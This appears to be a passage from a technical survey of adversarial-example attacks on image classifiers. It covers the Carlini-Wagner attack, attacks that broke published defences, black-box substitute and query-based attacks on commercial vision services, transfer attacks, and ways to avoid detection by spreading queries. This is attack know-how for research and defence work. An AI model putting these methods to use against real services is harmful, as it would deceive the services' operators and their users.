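Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. PGD clips them after each step, but clipping interferes with optimisers that carry over momentum from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each altered pixel as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

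and searched over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any value of w gives a legal pixel: 0 gives mid-grey, and 3 gives 0.9975. They could then use Adam, a standard optimiser with momentum, which reached the same quality as plain gradient descent in far fewer steps.

The choice of loss matters more than this tanh change of variables, the attack's best-known trick. For the margin loss and random targets, the average distortion was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping built into the loss.

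The attack still needs a value for c. On MNIST, it rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the distortion grew as c increased. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, this choice gave a distance within 5% of the best found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. To avoid poor local minima, they also restart the search from random points around the original, no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

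The search treats pixel values as continuous, but an image file stores 256 levels, and rounding to those levels can undo a very small perturbation. When that happens, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time until the model assigns the target label again. Carlini and Wagner report that this repair never failed.

A final parameter, κ, controls how confidently the network assigns the image to the target class. Replacing the 0 in the margin formula with −κ makes the search continue until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. Setting κ to 0 gives the smallest change, and larger values generally require larger changes.

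### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel, which estimates how much the change contributed. It restores the pixel that contributed least to its original value and freezes it. It then runs the L2 attack on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution to save time, and stops when the attack fails. A simpler rule, freezing the pixel with the smallest change, gave L0 distances 1.5 times as high.

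L-infinity causes a different problem. Only the largest change counts, so its gradient ignores all the others. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the gradient pushes down the first and lets the second grow, and on the next step their roles may reverse. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0).

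The threshold τ starts at 1. Each time the attack gets all the changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again. It stops when it fails.

### Results on ordinary and distilled networks

All three versions succeeded on every image in the tests. The table gives average distances for random targets, where L0 is the number of pixels changed. The distilled networks used T = 100.

| Version | MNIST | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, distilled | ImageNet |
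|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 | 410 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.006 |

The ImageNet photographs have 89,401 pixels each, so 410 pixels is less than half a percent of the image. An L-infinity distance of 0.006 is about one and a half of the 256 grey levels.

For L2, the paper compares the attack with DeepFool, a fast method that accepts any wrong label. When Carlini and Wagner counted only the easiest target for each image, the attack's average distance was 1.36 on MNIST, against DeepFool's 2.11, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85.

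The L-infinity improvement was smaller. With random targets, FGSM reached the chosen label on only 42% of MNIST images and 2% of ImageNet images, whatever the step size. But the basic iterative method succeeded at least 99% of the time on all three datasets, at distances of 0.19 on MNIST, 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, it found smaller changes than the new attack (0.0078 versus 0.0092), despite the paper's claim that its attacks are "never worse". The new L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

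The attacks succeeded every time despite distillation. Carlini and Wagner say distillation added almost no value, which slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the average L2 distance rose by about 80% to 0.60, still a small change to an image with 3,072 values. On MNIST, they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and the distance to an adversarial example (a correlation of −0.05). JSMA's success rate fell sharply over the same range, so the apparent benefit of higher temperatures came from JSMA's weakness as an attack.

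They also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network with high values of κ and gave the resulting images to a distilled one. At κ = 40, nearly all the images fooled the distilled network. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant.

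### Testing a defence with an attack made for it

Papernot and colleagues had tested their defence with a strong attack, but it was designed for undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner concluded that a defender who sees an attack fail should find out why, because the cause may be superficial and easy to fix. They recommended testing any new defence both with a powerful attack on the defended model itself and with high-confidence adversarial examples transferred from an undefended model.

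Many later defences passed such tests only because their gradients were misleading. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by the defence's design. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

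For most of the seven, Athalye and colleagues worked out what was wrong with the gradient and replaced it with a better one. Three cases show how:

| Defence | What spoils the gradient | What the attack does | Accuracy reported by the defenders | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s, which changes only in jumps | Uses a smooth ramp in its place when computing gradients | 50% | 0% |
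| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Gives a different gradient on every run | Averages the gradient over many random versions | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Cleans the image first, through a computation so long that gradients vanish | Treats the cleaning step as if it returned the image unchanged | 46% | 9% |

The substitution in the first and third rows is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker uses the real network in the forward pass and the substitute only in backpropagation, so the gradient is slightly wrong but still useful. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random versions as computationally impossible.

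Thermometer encoding could make an adversarially trained network less robust. The combination had a reported accuracy of 80%, which fell to 30% under the new attack. Mądry's adversarially trained network, which does not use the encoding, kept 47%. Mądry's defence was one of two in the study that did not obfuscate gradients.

Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is complete, uses full knowledge of it, and obeys only the limits of the threat model. They also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

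- A one-step attack beats a repeated one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each sign shows that the gradient attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist, but a defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had begun to mistakenly treat the list as a sufficient test.

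Asking defenders to attack their own work has not solved the problem either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A standard test such as AutoAttack can therefore show that a defence is weak, but a defence that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken. It counts adversarial training and certified defences among the few that have held up, though the proofs for certified defences usually cover only perturbations too small to see.

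### How the attack ranks now

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under equal conditions. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total through the network per image, or about 1,000 gradient steps. An attack's score measures how close its distances come to the shortest found by any of the attacks, with a maximum of 100%.

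The Carlini–Wagner attack does not rank in the top five for any norm. The best implementation of its L2 version came within three points of the leading attack on three of the five CIFAR-10 networks, including the undefended one. It fell much further behind on a network that obscures its gradients (79.0% against 95.8%) and on one with a certified defence (60.3% against 88.7%). The L-infinity version is among the five worst on CIFAR-10, with an average score of 62.5%. It took 2,314 seconds, while a PGD implementation scored above 90% in 282 seconds.

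The limit on passes puts the attack at a disadvantage. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, which is 200 times AttackBench's limit. Cinà and colleagues therefore had to shorten both the search for c and each run. The score also depends on the software library. On the undefended network, the L2 version scored 96.0% in one library and 65.3% in another.

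Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient at each step so that its size no longer determines how far the image moves, and many also shrink their steps as they go. DDN ("decoupling direction and norm") is the highest-ranked L2 attack on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It scored 92.9% on CIFAR-10 in the same 1,000 steps.

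## Papernot et al. (2016-2017): attacking a model known only by its answers

Companies that offer image classification over the internet usually keep their models' parameters secret. A customer uploads an image and gets a label back. L-BFGS, PGD, JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack all need gradients, so an outsider can't run them directly on such a service. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) instead used the service's answers to train a substitute model, attacked the substitute, and sent the resulting images to the service.

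Their attacker can submit any image but sees only the most probable label, not the probabilities. The attacker knows what kind of input the model takes and what the classes are, but not the architecture, the parameters or the training data. The goal is to make the model give any wrong label.

Szegedy's and Biggio's groups had already transferred adversarial examples from one model to another, but they had used real data similar to the attacked model's training data. Training a deep network normally takes tens of thousands of labelled images, which an outsider may not have. The new attack starts with about a hundred images and generates the rest.

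### Growing a training set

The attack has six steps:

1. Collect a small set of images of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute. For images, a convolutional network is the obvious choice.
3. Send each new image to the attacked model and record the label.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the images labelled so far.
5. Make one new image from each existing one, add the new images to the set, and return to step 3.
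6. After a few rounds, run FGSM or JSMA on the substitute and submit the results to the attacked model.

Step 5 is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. It makes each new image with the formula

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x)).

Here y is the label that the attacked model gave to x, F_y is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The gradient is one row of the Jacobian matrix that JSMA uses. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the attacker should ask about images in directions where the output changes quickly, because learning the attacked model's boundaries takes more labels there. They also tried choosing new images with random noise, but the substitutes trained on those images failed to learn.

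Suppose the substitute in the four-pixel example has the weights (4, −2, 1, 1) and the attacked model labels (0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5) as "A". A step of λ = 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and raises the substitute's score from 2 to 2.8, so the new image is further from the boundary. A step of λ = −0.1 gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and lowers the score to 1.2, which is closer to the boundary.

Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the sign of λ every few rounds improved the substitutes. They reason that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their allowed range, where clipping cancels the change. The example suggests that the reversal may also help because only the negative steps move towards the boundary the substitute has to learn.

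### Counting the queries

The set doubles in every round. Starting with 100 images, the attacker has 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 after six rounds and must query the model once for each. Ten rounds would require 102,400 queries, which might exceed a service's quota or attract attention.

Reservoir sampling, a way to pick a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length, keeps this growth in check. The attacker lets the set double for the first σ rounds, then makes only κ new images per round. For n starting images and ρ rounds, the number of queries falls from

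n · 2^ρ to n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ).

With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds require 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. Ten rounds require 800 + 2,800 = 3,600.

Reservoir sampling saves queries but makes the substitute a slightly less accurate copy of the attacked network. After nine rounds against an MNIST network, a basic substitute gave the same label as the attacked network on 78.01% of test digits. Alternating the sign of λ raised this to 89.28%, and then adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90%.

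Recovering a model's exact parameters takes far more queries than training a substitute. Papernot and colleagues cite an attack by Tramèr and others that used 108,200 queries to extract the 2,225 parameters of a small network. The substitutes Papernot's group trained had more than 100,000 parameters but needed 2,000 queries, because they only had to approximate the attacked model's decision boundaries.

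### Tests on commercial services

MetaMind was an online service that trained a network on data its customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and, 36 hours later, had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but they could not see its architecture or parameters. They trained two substitutes, one from MNIST test digits and one from digits they drew with a laptop trackpad. They then ran FGSM on each substitute with ε = 0.3.

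| Starting images | Substitute's accuracy before the first doubling | Accuracy after six doublings | Adversarial examples MetaMind misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test digits | 24.86% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 trackpad digits | 18.70% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The paper's figure of 6,400 queries fits the trackpad set. By the same formula, the 150 MNIST digits would have required 9,600. The second substitute was a poor classifier, but its adversarial examples worked nearly as well as those from the first.

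A test on traffic signs gave a similar result. Papernot and colleagues trained a network of their own to recognise 43 types of German sign, then attacked it through three substitutes with different architectures. At ε = 0.3, the attacked network misclassified 64.24% to 69.03% of the adversarial examples. The least accurate substitute, at 60.12%, did as well as the other two or better. (The pixel values had been rescaled, so this ε is not on the usual 0-to-1 scale.)

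The team next uploaded MNIST to Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services, which produced classifiers with about 92% accuracy. This time they trained two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a logistic regression model (a softmax classifier without hidden layers). The table shows how many adversarial examples each service misclassified at ε = 0.3.

| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression |
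|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

According to Amazon's documentation, its service trained logistic regression models, which probably explains why a logistic regression substitute did so well with 800 queries. Google had not disclosed its method.

These tests were realistic in that the researchers knew almost nothing about the services' models, but they were easy in other respects. The team had trained the models through its own accounts on one of the simplest image datasets, and an ε of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 now common for colour photographs. Larger images also need more queries. For the traffic signs, two of the substitutes started from 1,000 images, and six doublings of that come to 64,000, more than the 35,000 used to train the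 attacked network.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, tried the method and got weaker results. They started from 150 images, ran five rounds, and gave the substitute the same architecture as the attacked network. FGSM with ε = 0.4 then fooled the attacked network on 40.6% of MNIST digits and 76.1% of CIFAR-10 images, or 7.48% and 11.48% when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Papernot's team had reported 75.74% on MNIST with the same ε and a substitute that also shared the attacked network's architecture, but the two teams attacked different networks. Chen and Zhang's team considered the method impractical for large ImageNet networks because the substitute would need so much capacity and so many labelled images.

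### Transfer between kinds of model

An attacker may not know whether a service uses a neural network. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, therefore measured how often adversarial examples transferred between five kinds of MNIST classifier. Two were a neural network and logistic regression. The others were a linear support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples; a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels; and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns the label of the most similar training image.

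FGSM works directly on only the first two. For nearest neighbours, the researchers attacked a smoothed version in which every training image contributes according to how close it is to the input. For the support vector machine, they moved the image directly against the weights of its correct class. For the decision tree, they found a nearby branch that ended in a different label and changed only the pixels tested along the way.

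Papernot et al. first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of the adversarial examples made for one another, and neural networks misclassified at least 49%. Support vector machines, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were more resistant to examples made for other models of their own kind.

Transfer between different kinds of model varied widely. The decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the adversarial examples, depending on the model they were made for, while the neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression. A vote among all five models still misclassified up to 44.14% of the examples.

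The comparison is not entirely fair. The researchers matched the average size of the perturbations for most of the attacks at 11.5%, measured by the sum of the changes, but the perturbations made on the decision tree averaged only 1.05%. Their smaller size may explain the low transfer from the tree.

The kind of substitute also matters when the attacker trains it from labels. With both refinements, network substitutes agreed with four of the five kinds of attacked model on about 77% to 83% of test digits, but with the decision tree on only 48%. A support vector machine substitute agreed with another support vector machine on 79.80% of digits but with a neural network on 11.98%, little better than guessing. A network or logistic regression is therefore the safer choice for an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model they are attacking.

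### Why hiding gradients does not stop a substitute

Defensive distillation makes a network's gradients vanish but barely changes its decision boundaries. An attacker can therefore use the network's labels to train a substitute without distillation, and the substitute will have usable gradients. Papernot and colleagues tested this on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when applied directly to the distilled networks, but the adversarial examples it produced on a substitute succeeded against them at every temperature.

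They saw a similar effect with adversarial training. The next table gives FGSM's success rate against networks trained on FGSM examples.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Attack computed on the defended network | Attack computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, an attacker without the parameters did better than one who had them. Athalye and colleagues later listed this as a warning sign of masked gradients. Training with the larger ε blocked the substitute attack, but both attacks in this test used a single step, and Mądry's group found that PGD still fools networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε.

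A substitute trained only on labels can also fail against defences that hide gradients. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, gave the attacker slightly more access by letting it see the logits. They added different amounts of random noise to the images they wanted to alter and trained the substitute to reproduce the defended model's logits on these noisy copies. The attack broke thermometer encoding and three other defences. Two earlier black-box attacks, including Papernot's, missed adversarial examples that the new method found, so a defender who had tested only with the earlier attacks would have overestimated the defence.

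### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker can also do without a substitute and search for each adversarial example by querying the attacked model itself. Chen and Zhang's attack, ZOO (for "zeroth-order optimisation"), applies to services that return a probability for every class. It minimises nearly the same objective as the Carlini–Wagner attack, with the logarithms of the probabilities in place of the logits, and estimates each derivative from two queries:

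∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h.

The vector eᵢ selects pixel value i, and h is 0.0001. In the four-pixel example, raising the first pixel by h gives a score of 2.0004 and lowering it gives 1.9996. The difference divided by 0.0002 is 4, the pixel's weight.

Inception v3 takes images with 268,203 values, so at two queries per value, one complete gradient would take 536,406 queries. The Carlini–Wagner attack needs hundreds of gradients or more. ZOO therefore updates only 128 values at a time. For large images, it also searches for a coarse 32-by-32 perturbation and enlarges it to fit.

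On MNIST, ZOO fooled the network on every image, with an average L2 distance of 1.50, against 1.48 for the white-box attack. On Inception v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images with a limit of 192,000 derivative estimates (about 384,000 queries) per image. The average distance was 1.20, about three times that of the white-box attack. A targeted attack that made the network classify an image of a bagel as a grand piano ran for 20,000 rounds, or about 5 million queries.

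### Walking along the boundary

ZOO fails if the service returns only labels, because a tiny change to one pixel almost never changes the label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, start instead from an image that already has the wrong label and bring it closer to the original. The starting image can be random noise for an untargeted attack, and is any image of the desired class for a targeted one.

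Each round of their Boundary Attack starts with a random sideways step that keeps the distance from the original image the same. If the label is still wrong, the attack tries a small step towards the original and keeps the new image if the label stays wrong. The attack adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half succeed, which means the boundary is roughly flat at that scale.

The final images were about as close to the originals as those from the best gradient attacks, but on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the search took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. An attacker who only wants a change that is hard to see needs far fewer queries. Distillation gave little protection, since it raised the median squared distance on MNIST only from 0.0036 to 0.0042.

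Brendel's group also attacked two models that the company Clarifai had trained for its customers, one for brand logos and one for celebrities. These were more realistic targets than the models Papernot's team had trained through its own accounts. Using only the name Clarifai returned for each image, the attack found adversarial images for both models. The models were harder to fool than ImageNet networks, and some of the adversarial images had slightly visible noise.

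The Boundary Attack wastes every query in which a step fails. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Their attack first finds a point on the boundary by bisecting the line between the original and an adversarial image. It then sends the model at least 100 copies of that point, each shifted slightly in a random direction u. The average

(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u

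estimates the direction of the gradient. B is the number of copies, δ the size of the shift, and φ is +1 if the copy has a wrong label and −1 if it does not. The attack moves in that direction, bisects back to the boundary and repeats. The table shows median L2 distances on ResNet-50 after a fixed number of queries per image.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
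|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and 1.2 million take 11 hours.

### Random squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the part of AutoAttack that uses scores instead of gradients. It relies on the observation that successful L-infinity perturbations usually change nearly every value by the full ε. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes of +ε and −ε. In each round it picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

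With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3 and 73 on ResNet-50. For a third network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were usually enough. Changing a square patch takes fewer queries than changing scattered pixels because convolutional networks apply small square filters, and a square patch fills more of them completely. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels instead, the average on ResNet-50 rose to 339 queries.

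Masked gradients don't affect Square Attack's search. On Mądry's MNIST network, which was trained against L-infinity attacks, PGD with an L2 limit of 2.5 and 100 restarts left 36.0% accuracy, while Square Attack left 2.4%.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Labels | 800 in total | 96.19% of 10,000 digits misclassified by Amazon's model, ε = 0.3 |
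| ZOO | Scores | About 384,000 per image | 88.9% success on Inception v3, average L2 distance 1.20 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 1.2 million per image | Search complete on ResNet-50 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 20,000 per image | Median L2 distance 0.84 on ResNet-50 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 73 per image on average | 100% success on ResNet-50, ε = 0.05 |

Square Attack's advantage comes partly from its easier goal. It stops once a change within a fixed size limit produces a wrong label, while ZOO, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump keep searching for the smallest change that does. In the substitute attack, the attacker queries the service only to train the substitute, and can then alter any number of images without further queries.

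### Fewer queries, and the risk of detection

Recent work concentrates on services that return only a label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) notes that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often give outsiders only the label, and proposes an attack method that converges faster.

Targeted attacks are the hardest case. HopSkipJump starts from an arbitrary image of the target class, and its designers warned that a bad start could trap the search. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, look for a better starting point. They change every pixel value by the same amount r, and take the sign of each change from the difference between the original and an image of the target class. On ImageNet, 10.12% of these sign patterns reached the target class at some value of r, compared with 0.52% when the pattern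 came from an image of some other class. The attack generates many varied patterns and tests each with one query until one works, then flips blocks of signs to reduce r. With limits of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay had a higher success rate than five other label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It also outperformed them against adversarially trained models.

An attacker who sends fewer queries is also harder to notice. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump send long runs of nearly identical images, which Chen and colleagues point out a service could treat as fraud and block. Papernot's team had already observed that an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. Substitute training is less obvious because its queries are derived from a hundred or more different images, and after training the attacker sends the service only the finished adversarial examples.

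## Liu et al. (2016): attacking several models at once so that the result transfers

An attacker can make adversarial examples on freely available networks, without querying the target service first, and send it only the finished images. The attacker then doesn't need to train a substitute or send queries that might look suspicious, but the attack works only if the examples transfer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured transfer on ImageNet, where a network chooses among 1,000 labels. Earlier studies had mostly used small images such as MNIST digits. Untargeted examples made on one network usually fooled other networks too, but targeted examples almost never made them give the target label.

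Liu et al. used five public networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet, with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They tested on 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they picked a target label by hand, with a very different meaning from the true label. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

### Any wrong label or a chosen one

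To attack a single network, Liu and colleagues ran the Adam optimiser for 100 steps. Their formula includes a penalty on distance, but they set its weight to zero because they could control the distortion through the step size.

Small steps gave untargeted examples with a distortion of 1.2 to 1.6. These always fooled the network they were made on, but the other networks still labelled 84% to 100% of them correctly. With larger steps, the distortion rose to about 23 and the other networks labelled only 5% to 39% of the examples correctly. Random noise of that size left them 67% to 86% accurate. Szegedy's group had seen the same pattern on digits.

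A single step along the gradient transferred about as well as the 100-step search. At the same distortion, the other networks labelled 7% to 25% of the images correctly.

The targeted attack made the network it was computed on assign the chosen label to every image, but the other networks assigned that label to only 0% to 4% of the images. Raising the distortion to about 31 brought the highest figure to 5%. The target was among another network's five most likely labels for no more than 10% of the images. Single-step targeted attacks usually failed even on the network they were computed on, because they only search along a line through the original image, and few labels occur along any one line. In a plane that Liu and colleagues plotted around one photograph, no network assigned more than 21 of its 1,000 labels.

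Some wrong labels transfer, but the attacker can't choose them. When two networks both misclassified an untargeted example made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time. If errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, the figure would be about 0.1%.

### The ensemble attack

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. Their ensemble attack therefore looks for an altered image x* that solves

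minimise −log(α₁J₁(x*)ₜ + … + αₖJₖ(x*)ₜ) + λ d(x, x*).

Jᵢ(x*)ₜ is the probability network i assigns to the target label t, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The second term penalises distance from the original image x. With one network, the objective is the sum of cross-entropy and distance. The untargeted version instead lowers the combined probability of the correct label.

In the experiments, Liu and colleagues weighted the networks equally and again set λ to zero. At each step, they computed a separate Adam update for each network and added the updates. Brown and colleagues later attacked five networks at once to make their printed patch.

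A simple example shows why this should help. Suppose the gradient of each network's score for the target label has two parts, one of length 1 that all the networks share and one of length 3 that is unique to that network, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. A step of length 1 along one network's gradient then raises that network's score by 3.16, but any other network's by only 0.32.

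Averaging the gradients of four networks leaves the shared part at length 1 and shrinks the parts specific to each network to a combined length of 1.5. A step of length 1 along this average raises the score of each of the four networks by 1.80, which is 43% less than when attacking that network alone. It raises the score of a fifth network by 0.55, which is 75% more than a step computed from a single network would.

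To test the attack, Liu and colleagues left out each network in turn and attacked the other four. The table shows how often the network they left out gave a wrong label in the untargeted attack, or the target label in the targeted one. For comparison, the single-network columns give the best result from attacking just one of the other four.

| Network left out | Untargeted, best single network | Untargeted, ensemble | Targeted, best single network | Targeted, ensemble |
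|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The untargeted ensemble examples also needed less distortion, about 17 instead of 23. The targeted ones needed more, about 30, which is nearly twice the maximum under a budget of 16/255. But single-network attacks with that much distortion still reached the target at most 5% of the time, so the added distortion does not explain the improvement.

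The figures for the ResNets probably overstate how well the attack would work for someone who knows nothing about the target model, because the ensemble used against each ResNet included two other ResNets. GoogLeNet, which had no closely related model in the ensemble, assigned the target label to only 11% of the images.

The attack did not always work on the networks in the ensemble either. They gave the target label 63% to 99% of the time, because the objective only requires a high average probability. If three networks give the target a probability of 0.98 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.735 and the loss is only 0.31.

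### The test on Clarifai

Liu and colleagues then tried their images on Clarifai's image-labelling service. They knew neither its training data nor its type of model, whereas Papernot's group had supplied the training data for the services it attacked. Clarifai's labels also differed from ImageNet's, so Liu and colleagues had to judge by eye whether its answers fitted.

Clarifai's labels for the 100 original photographs were correct. Most of the untargeted examples fooled it, whether they came from VGG-16 alone or from an ensemble of four networks. The targeted examples gave these results:

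| Targeted examples made on | Labels unrelated to the original | Labels close to the target |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks (all but ResNet-152) | 76% | 18% |

For a photograph of rosehips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". For a pug with the target "sea lion", it returned "sea seal" and "ocean". The 18% is rough because it depends on what counts as close, but the same people judged both sets of images, and the ensemble's images succeeded nine times as often.

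### Shared boundaries

Liu and colleagues compared the input gradients of their five networks and found them almost at right angles to one another. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had attributed transfer to models learning similar weights, but if that were the whole explanation, the gradients should have been similar.

Two networks' gradients can be almost at right angles and still be related. These networks take about 150,000 pixel values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.03 would look like zero in a table but would be ten times what chance produces, and that much agreement could matter over a long step. In the simple model above, two networks' gradients have a cosine of only 0.1, and the ensemble attack still benefits from the part they share.

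The decision boundaries were much more similar across networks than the gradients were. For a photograph of an anemone fish, Liu and colleagues plotted each network's labels in a plane that contained VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline for all five networks. Along the gradient, the three ResNets shared their first wrong label, "orange". Further out, the labels differed even among the ResNets.

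This fits the finding that untargeted examples transfer more easily than targeted ones. An untargeted example only has to leave the region of the correct label, and the boundary of that region is roughly the same across the networks. A targeted example has to reach a particular region further away, and those regions differ much more between networks. Unlike the other networks, VGG-16 also had a small hole in its correct region where it assigned wrong labels. An attack that makes the smallest possible change could end up in such a hole, which would explain why minimal changes transfer so badly.

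The plots show only a few slices of a very large space, all taken around one photograph. They also show that the networks agree but don't explain why.

### Shared features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the agreement to the training data. For a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, they define a feature as any function f(x) of the image x, and call it useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if small perturbations chosen to do the most damage can make that average negative. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network uses such features as readily as a visible ear or tail. Two networks trained on similar data would then learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features would fool both.

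Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about the target class:

1. Take each training image and choose a wrong label for it by a fixed rule that depends on its true class.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network gives it that wrong label.
3. Store the altered image with the wrong label as if it were correct.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

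Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network correctly classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. With wrong labels chosen at random, the figure was 63.3%, but Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a little visible information may leak into that version. The fixed rule excludes this, because relying on anything visible in its images would lead the network to the wrong answer.

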